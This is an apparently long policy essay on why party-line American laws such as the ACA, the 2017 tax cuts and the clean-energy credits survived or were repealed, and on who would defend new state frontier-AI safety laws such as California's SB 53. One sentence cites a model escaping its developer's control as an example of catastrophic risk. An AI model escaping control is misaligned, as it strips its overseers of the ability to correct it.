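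Premiums also rose by a median of 20% in 2026. *How Much and Why ACA Marketplace Premiums Are Going Up in 2027* (McGough, Ortaliza and colleagues, 2026) found that insurers requested a median increase of 15% for 2027. KFF later put the average increase in benchmark premiums for 2027 at 13%.

Healthier customers were more likely to leave, which raised the average cost of covering those who stayed. This is how a death spiral begins, but the effect has been modest so far. Insurers estimated that it added about four percentage points to premiums in 2026 and would add another four in 2027, according to KFF. Rising medical costs increased premiums more. The original credits still protect most customers from higher premiums, so a spiral is most likely among people who earn too much to receive them.

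As predicted, smaller credits seem to have hurt the exchanges more than the end of the mandate did. Sign-ups fell by only about 3% when the mandate's penalty ended in 2019, then held steady in 2020. But the comparison is imperfect, because officials were also removing customers and tightening enrolment rules in 2026.

Some insurers decided the smaller market was not worth staying in. Aetna left in 2026. By the end of July, Ortaliza, Lo and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking Insurer Participation Changes in the ACA Marketplaces in 2027*, had counted seven insurers that planned to leave some or all of their states and five that planned to enter new ones. Cigna, which had more than 350,000 exchange customers in 11 states, said it saw too little potential for growth. By November at least 11 insurers were leaving, including UnitedHealth, according to The Week's *Insurers flee healthcare markets ahead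 of open enrollment*. An insurer that leaves has less reason to lobby for the exchanges, so cuts to a law can also reduce the lobbying that protects it.

### After the November 2026 elections

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026. The day after the vote, CBS News' *Democrats' election rout is poised to dramatically reorder federal health policy* put them at no fewer than 237 House seats and 54 Senate seats. Voters had told pollsters that health care costs were one of their main concerns, but they had many other reasons to vote against the president's party, including a war with Iran.

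By late November, Congress had not restored the enhanced credits or reversed the Medicaid cuts. Republicans still hold the majority until the new members take office on January 3, 2027. The Rio Times' *What the New Congress Means for Your Money* notes that government funding runs out on December 11, so lawmakers must reach some agreement before the new Congress meets. National Journal's *Committee leaders seek new pay-fors for potential health care package* (2026) reports that committee leaders were looking for ways to pay for a possible health bill.

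House Democrats have larger plans for the new year. A September memo to their leader, Hakeem Jeffries, proposed making the enhanced credits permanent and reversing the Medicaid cuts within the first 100 hours, according to Legal 500's *5 Things To Know About Healthcare Policy After The Midterms* (2026). *Big Win Sets Up Democrats To Intensify Probe of Trump's Obamacare Purge* (Appleby, 2026) reports that Democrats also want to know how officials chose the 760,000 people whose coverage they cancelled in September. Once Democrats control committees, they can issue subpoenas without the president's consent.

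Any new law will need Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both chambers. Trump told Politico after the election that he did not want to spend two years "vetoing everything", so a deal on the credits is possible. Larry Levitt of KFF thinks Democrats cannot achieve their whole agenda while Trump is president. The Medicaid cuts may be especially hard to reverse because they do not expire. Republicans can keep them by blocking any bill that would reverse them, just as the ACA's defenders kept the law in 2017 by blocking repeal.

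## How other party-line laws have fared

The ACA is only one law, and it nearly failed more than once. To find out whether its survival is typical, we can look for patterns across hundreds of laws or compare it closely with a few similar ones. Studies of hundreds of laws are less likely to be distorted by luck, but very few of the laws they cover passed on party lines.

### When Congress repeals laws

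The political scientist Jordan Ragusa followed landmark laws enacted between 1951 and 2006 and recorded when Congress repealed any of their original provisions. He summarised the results in LegBranch's *The Likelihood of “Repealing Health Care”* (2010), a few months after the ACA passed. He used event-history analysis, which medical researchers use to study how long patients survive, to estimate a "hazard", here the chance that a law loses at least one provision during a given two-year Congress.

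The hazard rises for about ten years after a law passes and then falls steadily. It is 25% lower under divided government and 20% lower when the party that passed the law still controls at least one chamber. For example, a hazard of 20% would fall to 15% under divided government, and to 12% if the party that passed the law also held a chamber.

Ragusa estimated a 52% chance that Congress would repeal some part of the ACA in 2011 or 2012 if Republicans won only the House. Republicans did win only the House, and in April 2011 Congress repealed a rule requiring businesses to file tax forms for any supplier they paid more than $600. Democrats disliked that rule too, and nobody's insurance depended on it, but Ragusa's measure counts its repeal the same as it would have counted the end of the Medicaid expansion. Long laws also have more provisions that Congress could repeal, and Ragusa guessed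 that the ACA had about 1,300.

A later study, Ragusa and Birkhead's *Parties, Preferences, and Congressional Organization* (2015), counted only major repeals and found 89 between 1877 and 2012, or about 1.3 per Congress. Their *Understanding when and why Congress repeals laws* (2015) explains that repeals were most likely when the majority party was united and had just returned to power after a long time in the minority. The two conditions reinforce each other. In their model, a one-standard-deviation increase in Republican unity would have roughly tripled the likelihood of repeal when the party took both chambers in 1995, but more unity made no difference for a party that had controlled both chambers throughout the previous decade.

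The failed repeal of 2017 fits this pattern, because Republicans were divided and had already held the House for six years. Ragusa and Birkhead also found that Congress was especially likely to repeal tax laws, and the ACA's taxes were among the first parts repealed. The law's history fits the ten-year peak less well. Congress repealed several of those taxes in 2019, close to the predicted peak, but made its largest cuts to coverage in 2025, when the law was 15 years old and should have been fairly safe.

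Most federal programmes survive after the party that created them loses power. UChicago News' *Harris School professors study the lifespan of legislation* describes research on all 2,059 federal programmes established between 1971 and 2003. Cuts were common, but a programme had about a 1% chance of being ended in each of its first ten years, and about 15% ended within 20 years, according to a discussion published by the Niskanen Center, a think tank. By that standard the ACA's survival is normal, although few of those programmes faced opponents as determined.

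### A forecast for 2025

In *Undoing Past Policies*, Ragusa applied this research to the Congress that took office in January 2025. He expected few important repeals, partly because a repeal bill gives leaders little to bargain with. They can add provisions to a new law to win over reluctant members, but a simple repeal can only restore what came before. The groups that benefit from a law will also fight hard to keep it, while the savings from repeal are spread thinly across taxpayers.

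Republicans controlled Congress and the presidency but had not been out of power for long. Ragusa therefore thought "modest tweaks" to the ACA were more likely than repeal of the Medicaid expansion. He also gave the clean-energy credits Democrats passed in 2022 "a good chance of surviving".

He was right that the expansion would survive, but the Medicaid cuts were not modest, and Congress ended many of the energy credits early. His point about bargaining applies to a bill that only repeals a law. In 2025 Republicans put the cuts in the same bill as tax cuts that nearly all of them wanted, so their leaders had plenty to bargain with.

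### How few laws pass on party lines

Party-line laws are much rarer than one might expect given the bitterness of American politics. From 1973 to 2016, an average of about two-thirds of the minority party's House members voted for each landmark law. This share did not clearly fall as the parties moved apart.

Majority parties in Congress rarely get most of what they want over the other party's opposition, even on the issues they care about most. Between 1985 and 2016, they set out 254 priorities in their leaders' opening speeches and in the bills reserved for those leaders. Congress passed nothing on 124 of them. The majority got most of what it wanted on only ten priorities where most of the other party voted no in both chambers and none of that party's top leaders supported the bill.

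The ten include the ACA, the Dodd–Frank financial law, Medicare's drug benefit, the Family and Medical Leave Act and the "motor voter" law on voter registration. All of these are still in force, so a law can last for decades even if most of the other party opposed it. But not all of them passed strictly on party lines. The Family and Medical Leave Act, for example, won dozens of Republican votes.

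The scarcity of party-line laws limits what we can learn from the large studies. A dataset of several hundred landmark laws will contain only a handful that passed on party lines. Nearly all of those come from periods when one party controlled both Congress and the presidency, and several come from 2009 and 2010. If these laws turn out to be fragile, we can't easily tell whether the cause was the party-line vote, the period or the subject.

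### Whether the vote itself makes a difference

Max Baucus defended his long search for Republican votes in 2009 by saying that a bipartisan health law would be "more durable". In *The bipartisan sustainability meme*, Nyhan called the claim plausible but said there was no evidence for it.

In the most relevant study, *Change, Continuity, and the Evolution of the Law*, Maltzman and Shipan (2008) examined how soon Congress amends significant laws. They found that laws written by a strong, unified coalition go longer without being amended. Ragusa found that laws passed under divided government were more durable, though the difference appeared only over a long period. The findings may differ because Ragusa counted repealed provisions, while Maltzman and Shipan counted amendments. A party that controls both Congress and the presidency might write a coherent law that needs little fixing but gives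 its opponents more reason to repeal parts of it.

In a later project report, Maltzman and Shipan add that less divisive laws last longer, and that laws that are both divisive and complex are more likely to end up in court. Both findings seem to support Baucus. But they measure divisiveness by the percentage of members who voted yes in the chamber with the closer vote, not by the number of votes from the other party.

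Nyhan (2009) explains in *Are bipartisan policies more sustainable?* that the measure treats two bills with 60 Senate votes as equally divisive, even if one needed far more support from the other party. When he wrote, Democrats held 59 seats, so a bill could get 60 votes with one Republican. In early 2001 each party held 50 seats, so a bill needed at least ten senators from the other party to reach 60.

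Nyhan contacted Shipan, who reanalysed the data and found no statistically significant relationship between the number of minority-party votes against a bill and its durability. No other study comes as close to a direct test. But the result, which Nyhan reported on his blog, was preliminary, and the data included so few party-line laws that Shipan could easily have missed a real effect.

Even a clear correlation between bipartisan support and a law's survival would be hard to interpret. Bipartisan laws might last because their opponents need to change more minds, or because compromises removed some of the reasons to attack them. A law's subject could also explain both the vote and whether the law lasted, since a question that divides the parties when a bill passes will probably still divide them afterwards. No study has isolated the effect of the party-line vote from these other causes.

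How Congress writes a law may matter more to its survival than who votes for it. Whyman (2016), in *The roots of legislative durability*, traced 268,935 provisions of federal law passed between 1789 and 2012. The most durable provisions tended to follow lengthy deliberation and to pass before the last moments of a session. A party can deliberate at length without winning over its opponents, as the Democrats did in 2009.

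A law can also provoke a fierce backlash without having passed on party lines. Of the three laws that provoked major repeal drives, only the ACA had passed that way. Prohibition had no partisan origin, and Mayhew and Yan note that most House Democrats voted for the Taft–Hartley Act, which their party then spent decades trying to change.

### Four laws to compare with the ACA

Individual cases can reveal causes that don't appear in the statistics. Three of the four laws in the table passed without any votes from the other party. The fourth, the Medicare Catastrophic Coverage Act of 1988, had strong support from both parties.

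| Law | Final votes | Who benefits | What happens if Congress does nothing | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean-energy credits (Inflation Reduction Act, 2022) | House 220–207, Senate 51–50 | Energy companies, manufacturers, and buyers of electric cars and home equipment | Most credits continue into the early 2030s | Congress ended many of them early in 2025 |
| 2017 tax law | House 224–201, Senate 51–48 | Companies and most people who pay income tax | The corporate tax cut continues, but most cuts for individuals end after 2025 | Congress made most of the expiring cuts permanent in 2025 |
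| Larger child tax credit (2021 relief law) | House 220–211, Senate 50–49 | Families with children, especially poor families | The increase ends after 2021 | It expired |
| Medicare Catastrophic Coverage Act (1988) | House 328–72, Senate 86–11 | Medicare patients with very high medical costs | The benefits and the extra premium continue | Congress repealed it in 1989 |

The 1988 law is the clearest evidence that bipartisan support is not enough to keep a law from being repealed. Econlib, an economics website, attributes the repeal to the law's extra premium, which gave a fairly small group of pensioners a strong reason to complain, while the larger group that gained had less reason to defend the law. A television crew filmed angry older voters surrounding the car of Dan Rostenkowski, the chairman of the House tax committee, who had to escape on foot.

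Republicans set most of the 2017 law's tax cuts for individuals to expire because Senate rules prevent a reconciliation bill from adding to deficits beyond the period it covers. When the cuts came up for renewal, Republicans again controlled Congress and the presidency, and they made most of them permanent in the July 2025 law. The Congressional Research Service's *Tax Provisions in P.L. 119-21, the FY2025 Reconciliation Law* describes the law's business tax breaks, including the deduction for pass-through businesses.

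Senate Republicans also avoided counting most of the cost of extending the tax cuts. Under the usual accounting, an extension would have added trillions of dollars to the deficit, but they measured the cost against the taxes people were already paying. The ACA's defenders could not do the same for the enhanced health insurance credits.

The tax cuts might have survived a Democratic victory too, at least in part. President Biden had promised not to raise taxes on anyone earning less than $400,000, and letting the cuts lapse would have broken that promise. The 2017 law resembles Social Security more than the ACA in that politicians in both parties were afraid to take its main benefit away from most recipients.

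The increase in the child tax credit, by contrast, did not last, even though its benefits were easy to see. Most eligible families received monthly payments from July to December 2021, worth up to $300 for each young child. Democrats still held the House, the Senate and the presidency when the increase expired. The House had passed an extension as part of a much larger bill, but the bill needed every Democratic senator's vote, and Joe Manchin would not support it. The credit returned to the $2,000 that Republicans had set in 2017. In 2025 they raised that amount slightly and made it permanent.

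A sunset can therefore end a law even while the party that wrote it is still in power. The monthly payments had also lasted only half a year, so families had little time to get used to them, let alone organise to keep them.

### The investment in Republican districts

The clean-energy credits should have been harder to repeal. The Inflation Reduction Act created or expanded 20 tax credits, according to the Congressional Research Service's *IRA Tax Credit Repeal in the FY2025 Reconciliation Law* (2025). Many of the law's backers hoped to gain politically as well as to reduce emissions. They expected communities to notice the new investment and reward Democrats for it, the political scientist Alexander Gazmararian told Heatmap, a climate news site.

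Kommenda, Osaka and Muyskens (2024) calculated in *See How Inflation Reduction Act Affecting Your Community* that congressional districts that voted for Trump in 2020 received three times as much clean-energy and manufacturing investment as those that voted for Biden.

Some of these projects would have gone ahead anyway, but the credits seem to have attracted investment. Certain areas that relied on fossil fuels qualified for larger credits and attracted 33% more renewable investment than similar areas that received the ordinary rate. Investment in solar manufacturing rose from $890 million to $10 billion in two years, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Congress's "One Big Beautiful Bill" Will Shrink Renewable Energy Investments*.

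Some Republicans responded as the law's designers had hoped. In 2024, 18 House Republicans asked Speaker Mike Johnson not to repeal the energy credits "prematurely", and Ragusa notes that they represented districts where companies were receiving large subsidies. But when the final bill passed the House by 218 votes to 214 in July 2025, only two Republicans voted against it, so at most two of the signers did. If two of its supporters had switched sides, the bill would have failed on a tie.

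### Which credits survived

The 2025 law treated some credits differently from others. The table draws on EESI, an environmental policy institute, for the household credits and on the law firm Holland & Knight (2025) for the electricity credits.

| Credit | What the 2025 law did |
|---|---|
| Electric vehicles | Ended the credits for vehicles bought after September 30, 2025 |
| Home energy equipment and efficiency improvements | Ended the main credits at the end of 2025 |
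| Wind and solar power | Kept the credit only for projects that began construction within a year or will be operating by the end of 2027 |
| Other clean electricity, such as nuclear and geothermal | Kept the full credit for projects that begin construction by 2033 |
| Solar and battery parts | Kept the manufacturing credit |
| Wind turbine parts | Ends the manufacturing credit after 2027 |

The 2022 law offered the same electricity credits to any technology that produced no net greenhouse gas emissions. Congress abandoned that neutral approach in 2025, according to Legis1. Trump had attacked wind and solar for years, and they lost the most. Nuclear and geothermal power, which many Republicans like, did much better.

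Wind and solar trade associations fought the cuts with little success. Oil companies and ethanol producers, which have closer ties to the Republican Party, wanted to keep the credits for carbon capture and clean fuels, and both credits survived. This suggests that an industry's relationship with the party in power can matter more than where its factories are, although Republicans may have preferred those technologies even without the lobbying.

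### Whether residents noticed the law

Few people knew much about the Inflation Reduction Act. In a Yale survey in autumn 2023, more than 40% of registered voters had heard nothing about it, according to Legal Planet's *Will Americans Ever Embrace the Inflation Reduction Act* (2023). *Communicating Policy* (Campbell, Lutzke and colleagues, 2024) cites another 2023 survey in which 77% of Americans were largely unaware of it.

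In *Why Biden-era clean energy investment policies had limited political returns*, Gazmararian, Jensen and Tingley (2026) surveyed more than 5,000 people in 2024 and compared their answers with how far they lived from new clean-energy projects. Democrats, Republicans and independents who lived near a project were all more likely to know about it, but no more likely to credit Biden.

The table shows the percentage of respondents who gave each politician at least some credit, as reported in DeSmith's *For policymakers, standing behind the curtain comes with risks*.

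| | Their governor | President Biden |
|---|---|---|
| All respondents | 49% | 41% |
| Democrats | 55% | 53% |
| Republicans | 46% | 31% |

The researchers also collected public statements about more than 300 projects. Company representatives commented on nearly all of them and tended to thank state and local officials, who control many of the permits. Governors spoke about projects from start to finish. Biden spoke often just after the law passed but less over time, and he was more likely to credit the 2021 infrastructure law, which had Republican support, than the Inflation Reduction Act.

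DeSmith notes that Biden may have kept quiet to protect projects in Republican areas. If so, the party-line vote indirectly weakened the law's defences, because supporters avoided mentioning a partisan law and residents had little chance to learn that the jobs depended on it. Companies also had good reason to avoid taking sides, because a factory has to operate under presidents of both parties.

The form of the benefit made the connection even harder to see. According to the University of Michigan's *Voters credit governors not Biden White House for clean energy projects*, voters found it hard to assign credit because a tax credit goes to a company, which may take years to build anything, and because state officials often share responsibility for the project. Someone who gets Medicaid may not know that the ACA paid for it, but the benefit does come directly from a government programme.

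The investment did not clearly change votes. *Green Industrial Policy in the Voting Booth* (2026), a study not yet peer-reviewed, compares counties that received investment with similar counties that did not. It finds that voters did not consistently reward or punish the party in power in the 2024 presidential, congressional and governors' elections.

Pike also finds no general effect, but estimates that Democrats gained two or three percentage points in communities that received investment and were under pressure from both global trade and the move away from fossil fuels. The gain might have helped in a few close races, but it was too limited to frighten most Republican members of Congress.

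### Why the money was not enough

In 2024 about half of Republicans thought that clean-energy projects helped their local economy. Under the theory that a threat builds support, some of these Republicans should have defended the clean-energy tax credits once Congress proposed to cut them. But they had only a few months to do so, and many had never heard of the law behind the credits.

The timing of the losses probably mattered as well. Wind farms already in operation kept their credits, as did households that had already bought electric cars. The losses fell mainly on unbuilt projects and on people who had not yet bought anything. People who would have worked at an unbuilt factory don't know they would have been hired, so they can't complain to their representative about losing the job. In 2017, by contrast, repealing the ACA would have taken insurance away from people who were using it.

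Members who wanted to save the credits also had to vote against everything else in the bill. A Republican with a battery factory in the district might have opposed a separate bill to end the credits, but would have found it much harder to vote against the party's tax cuts.

The CHIPS Act, a semiconductor law enacted a week before the Inflation Reduction Act, also gives companies large sums to build factories, many of them in Republican areas. Seventeen Republican senators and 24 Republican House members voted for the CHIPS Act, although Ragusa writes that virtually all Republicans voted against both laws. In 2025 Congress raised the CHIPS Act's main tax credit from 25% to 35% in the same bill that cut the energy credits.

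Many Republicans voted for the CHIPS Act because they already wanted to make more chips at home and depend less on Asia. That goal would have given them reason to keep the subsidies in 2025 even if they had voted against the law in 2022. So although the two laws were the same age and had similar beneficiaries, their different fates don't show that bipartisan votes protect a law.

### What separates the survivors

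Bipartisan support doesn't by itself determine whether a law survives. The ACA and the 2017 tax cuts passed on party lines and lasted, while the 1988 Medicare law had support from both parties and did not. Money for the other party's districts may not protect a law, and a law can fall even while the party that passed it holds power.

A more promising explanation is that a law survives when many people have received a regular benefit for several years and would quickly notice its loss. That was true of the ACA's coverage in 2017 and of the tax cuts in 2025. The clean-energy credits didn't fit this pattern because they mostly went to companies or rewarded a single purchase. The larger child credit was regular but too brief, and the 1988 law was only about a year old and had angered better-off pensioners before most people gained much from it.

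But the enhanced credits for health insurance contradict this explanation. Millions of people had relied on them for almost five years when Congress let them expire. The explanation needs a second condition, that the benefit either continues automatically or comes up for renewal when its supporters can pass a bill. The 2017 tax cuts met that condition because Republicans won the 2024 elections.

The two conditions together fit all six laws, but that is weak evidence, because an explanation that fits so few cases is easy to find. Two of the six laws survived, and there are 15 ways to choose two laws out of six, so a feature that belonged to two of the laws by chance would have a 1 in 15 chance of picking out exactly the survivors. Someone who tried ten unrelated features of this kind would have about an even chance of finding at least one perfect match. Combining features, as this explanation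 does, makes a lucky match even more likely.

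## Who would defend an AI safety law

The ACA's coverage lasted partly because patients and hospitals were already receiving money from it when opponents tried to take it away. An AI safety law pays almost nobody. It requires developers of the most capable AI models to take steps such as testing, incident reporting or outside audits, and when it works, an accident does not happen. Anyone who wants such a law to last therefore has to consider who, apart from its authors, would object to its repeal.

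### What the state laws require

States have written the main American AI safety laws. California enacted SB 53 in September 2025. New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), and Illinois followed with SB 315 that summer. The three laws are so alike that *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, calls them a "de facto national compliance standard".

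All three cover "frontier models", meaning those trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The heaviest duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish and follow a safety framework that explains how they test their models for dangerous abilities, what protections they apply and how they guard the models against theft. They must also publish a summary of their risk assessments with each new model and report "critical safety incidents" to the state.

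The laws target catastrophic risks, which they define as those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or destroy more than $1 billion of property, in a single incident. For example, a model might escape its developer's control or help someone make a biological weapon.

The table compares the three laws, based on the texts in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025), the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

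| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force from | January 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027, but frameworks and audits from January 1, 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Outside audit | Not required | Not required | Every year |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
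| Fees on large developers to run the law | None | Yes, in proportional shares | Yes, in proportional shares |

Only the state attorney general can sue for these penalties. In California, a safety employee can also sue her company if it punishes her for reporting a danger.

Earlier versions of the California and New York laws were tougher. California's 2024 bill, *SB 1047*, would have required annual outside audits from 2026, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act* describes SB 53 as narrower than earlier proposals. In New York, the original RAISE Act allowed penalties of up to $10 million for a first offence and $30 million for later ones, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for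 Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that Governor Kathy Hochul complained that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". The final version cut the maximum penalties by 90%.

Illinois brought back audits, requiring an outside auditor to check each year whether a large developer has complied with the rules on frameworks and transparency, and to assess its internal controls. The auditor can see unredacted documents, and the developer must publish a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. The developer chooses and pays the auditor, but the fee cannot depend on the findings, and neither side may have a financial interest in the other.

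California passed two further laws in September 2026 that deal with auditors. SB 813 requires a state agency to decide by January 2028 how it will designate "independent verification organisations" with expertise in AI risk. AB 1405 creates a public registry of AI auditors by January 2029, after which unregistered auditors may not sell the audits it covers, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). Neither law adds an audit to the duties in SB 53, and SB 813 explicitly does not require developers to hire one of the new organisations, according to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026).

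### Why the politics differ from the ACA's

In *The Politics of Regulation* (1980), the political scientist James Q. Wilson distinguished four kinds of politics, according to whether a policy's costs and benefits each fall on a few people or are spread across many. He thought that people organise when they individually have a lot at stake, and mostly don't when their share of a cost or benefit is small.

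| | A few people or firms pay | Nearly everyone pays |
|---|---|---|
| **A few gain** | Interest-group politics (labour law) | Client politics (farm subsidies) |
| **Nearly everyone gains** | Entrepreneurial politics (car safety and pollution rules) | Majoritarian politics (Social Security) |

The ACA's coverage provisions involved a good deal of client politics, since hospitals and low-income patients gained a lot and taxpayers shared much of the cost. An AI safety law would resemble the car safety rules, because a few developers would pay for it while everyone would get a slightly lower chance of disaster.

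Wilson called this kind of politics entrepreneurial because somebody has to take up the cause for people who have not organised, as Ralph Nader did for car safety in the 1960s. Three advocacy groups, Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project, did this for SB 53, according to the California Legislature's analysis, *SB 53* (2025). Wilson worried that after such laws pass, the public loses interest while the regulated firms keep paying attention.

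Some parts of the ACA also imposed costs on a few to benefit everyone slightly. The Medicare cost board and the Cadillac tax are the best examples, and Congress repealed both before either had done anything. So an AI safety law is more like the repealed parts of the ACA than the parts that survived.

The AI laws could cost companies much less than the Cadillac tax would have. In Illinois, the maximum penalty for a first violation is $1 million, which is at most 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue. Companies therefore have less reason to fight these laws, but they may also have less reason to change what they do.

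### When general-interest reforms last

Eric Patashnik also studied what he calls general-interest reforms, laws that take something from organised groups to benefit the public. In *Reforms at Risk* (2008) he argued that these laws last when firms make investments that depend on them and when the groups that opposed them lose the power to reverse them.

Airline deregulation met both conditions. In 1978 Congress voted to let airlines set their own fares and routes, and it later closed the board that had controlled them. Airlines spent heavily on new networks built around hub airports, new companies entered the market, and several older carriers went bankrupt. Soon almost no one was left who both wanted the old system and could have brought it back.

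The tax reform of 1986 did much worse. Congress closed many tax breaks in return for lower rates, but the same committees and lobbyists stayed in place, and within a few years Congress was adding tax breaks again.

After the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, the Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002 made listed companies pay outside auditors to check their financial controls. Companies complained about the expense, and Congress later exempted smaller and newly listed ones but kept the requirement for the largest. By then the largest companies had already built their control systems, and accounting firms were earning fees from checking them.

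In November 2000, the federal workplace safety agency issued a rule to reduce injuries from heavy lifting and repetitive work. Congress repealed it four months later, before employers had to comply with most of it. Unions fought for the rule, but no employer had redesigned a production line because of it, and no worker could point to an injury it had prevented. This lack of investment in the rule was only part of the reason for its repeal. A change of president also gave opponents the votes, and a special procedure let them repeal the rule by simple majority.

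The Illinois audits face the same kind of gap. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* presents the 2028 start as a chance to spend about a year and a half building the expertise that audits need. That is a good practical reason to wait, but the delay also gives opponents until 2028 to attack the requirement before anyone has earned a fee from it.

Patashnik's second condition, that a reform weaken its opponents, looks harder to meet. Airline deregulation bankrupted some of the airlines that had opposed it. An AI safety law would regulate companies that are growing very quickly, and nothing in the state laws would weaken them.

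### Auditors and evaluators

Auditors have the most direct stake, because Illinois will require every large developer to buy an audit each year, and repeal would end that income. But the market is likely to be small at first. If ten developers each paid $3 million for an audit, auditors would earn $30 million a year, whereas hospitals had billions of dollars at stake when they defended the ACA in 2017.

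So far, advocacy groups have lobbied more than people who sell audits. The California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) lists the non-profit Fathom as the bill's source. At a hearing on AB 1405, the head of the Transparency Coalition compared AI audits to the audited accounts that businesses rely on, according to a summary on Citizen Portal. The California Chamber of Commerce opposed that bill as drafted. Its representative called it "premature" because the field had no objective standards for judging an auditor's work.

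Large accounting firms could make this constituency much stronger. AB 1405 already exempts licensed accountants from some of its reporting and independence rules if they meet certain conditions, and the profession has experience lobbying for audit requirements. But accountants may know more about checking documents than about testing AI models.

An auditor's interests also differ from the public's. Illinois prohibits paying for a favourable result, but a developer can still hire a more lenient auditor the following year. Arthur Andersen, which audited Enron, earned more from advising the company than from auditing it. AI auditors that also sell consulting could face a similar temptation to go easy on their clients. Illinois bars a "financial interest" between auditor and developer but does not say whether consulting work counts as one.

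Another problem is that the Illinois auditor checks compliance with the law, which mostly means having a framework and following it. That is not the most important thing to check, because a company could pass with a framework that lets it release a dangerous model. Auditors would earn more if the checklist were longer, but a better test would not necessarily increase their income.

AB 1405 shows how independence rules can weaken as a bill moves along. An earlier version stopped auditors from taking a job with a company for 12 months after auditing it. The final version stops them only while they are taking part in the audit, so an auditor who hopes to work for a developer can start there as soon as the audit ends.

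### Liability insurers

Insurers might seem natural allies of safety rules, since they pay when things go wrong. Audits and incident reports would help them decide what to charge. Fire insurers once had similar reasons to support building codes.

But an insurer benefits only if it sells the cover, and in November 2025 the Financial Times reported that the large insurers AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked US regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from some policies. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for much of the industry, prepared optional exclusions for generative AI to take effect in January 2026. A few start-ups were selling specialised cover by then, including the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which combines insurance with its own audits of AI products.

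None of the three state laws requires developers to buy insurance, so insurers would lose very little if a legislature repealed them. A law that did require it would give insurers guaranteed customers, much as the individual mandate did.

Even then, insurers would care most about common claims, such as a chatbot giving a customer bad advice. An insurer whose policy pays a developer up to $50 million loses $50 million whether an accident costs $100 million or $100 billion. It would therefore do better to spend its money on preventing common claims than on preventing the rare catastrophe that the state laws describe. Insurers might also ask legislators to cap what developers can owe, which would reduce the insurers' risk without making the models safer.

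### Developers that already comply

The largest developers had safety frameworks before any state required them. SB 53 and the RAISE Act both include a finding that major developers already publish such frameworks voluntarily, but not all provide enough information. Repeal would save little money for a company that was already doing most of this, and it would free less careful rivals from having to do the same.

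Some companies have supported the laws on these terms. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in September 2025, shortly before it passed. In August, OpenAI had written to Governor Newsom asking California to accept compliance with federal or European arrangements instead of imposing separate state duties. Both companies welcomed New York's law in December and called for a national one.

This support does not mean the companies would defend a stricter law. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047 in 2024, when the bill still required audits. The later laws that companies accepted did not require them, and companies welcomed the RAISE Act after New York's governor had agreed to narrow it. Insurers treated the ACA in much the same way in 2017.

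Developers can weaken these laws from within because each writes its own framework. A company can be fined for breaking its framework, so its safest legal course is to promise less. A company that weakens a commitment must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, but no official has to approve the change. The laws also require developers to explain how they use "industry-consensus best practices", and large developers strongly influence that consensus. Under SB 813, the groups that advise on standards for auditors will include engineers from competing AI companies as well as safety experts.

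Large companies sometimes support regulation because it burdens their smaller competitors more than it burdens them. That is less of a concern here because the $500 million threshold exempts small developers from most of the duties. Established developers could still gain by asking legislators to lower the threshold.

### State agencies and attorneys general

New York is setting up an office in its financial regulator to run the RAISE Act, and Illinois gives the job of running its own law to its emergency management agency. Officials at both agencies will gain staff, information and some authority over a prominent industry, which they would lose if the laws were repealed. New York's office can also write rules, so it could adapt the law without waiting for the legislature.

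New York and Illinois charge large developers for the cost of running their laws, so the funding is better protected than in California, where SB 53 has no such fee. SB 53's plan for CalCompute, a public computing service, takes effect only if the legislature funds it. The ACA's workforce commission depended on funding in the same way, and it never met.

States still have far less at stake in these laws than in Medicaid. If New York lost the RAISE Act, the governor would only have to reassign the staff of one office. Attorneys general may be more useful defenders because they can go to court, as they did for the ACA in the Texas case. They could do the same if the federal government tried to override the state AI laws. SB 53 also has a severability clause, which the ACA lacked.

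Enforcers have their own preferences about what to enforce. Most attorneys general run for office, which gives them a reason to seek simple cases, and a missing document is much easier to prove in court than an inadequate test for biological weapons. Illinois pays its penalties into a fund connected with the attorney general, which gives that office another reason. An agency that relies on fees from a few companies may be reluctant to upset them, although it helps that the fees are compulsory.

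### Firms exposed to AI-enabled attacks

Banks, hospitals and software companies would suffer if AI models made hacking easier. Together they are far larger than the AI industry and know how to lobby, so they could be the strongest defenders on this list.

The three laws currently give hospitals and other potential targets of AI attacks little to defend. Developers send incident reports to the state, and the reports are exempt from public records laws. State officials may share them with other parts of government, but none of the laws requires a developer to warn a company attacked by the developer's model, so a hospital's security chief would notice no immediate difference if the laws were repealed.

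Businesses like these are also customers of AI developers, and they usually speak to legislators through general business groups. The California Chamber's opposition to AB 1405 suggests that such groups may care more about the burden of regulation than about their members' exposure to attack, though one bill about auditors is limited evidence. If exposed firms did become politically active, they would probably push the law towards computer security, which would do little about biological weapons. They might also ask for early access to powerful models for their own defence, which could spread dangerous abilities more widely.

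### Workers and parents

Among workers, the developers' own safety staff gain the most. California and Illinois protect them from retaliation if they report a serious danger, and large developers must give them a way to report anonymously inside the company. They understand the risks and would lose legal protection if the law were repealed. But there are few of them, and many own shares in their employers.

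Other workers worry more about losing their jobs to AI, which none of these laws addresses. SB 53 gives labour organisations three seats on the body that would plan CalCompute, but that body is no use to them until the legislature funds it.

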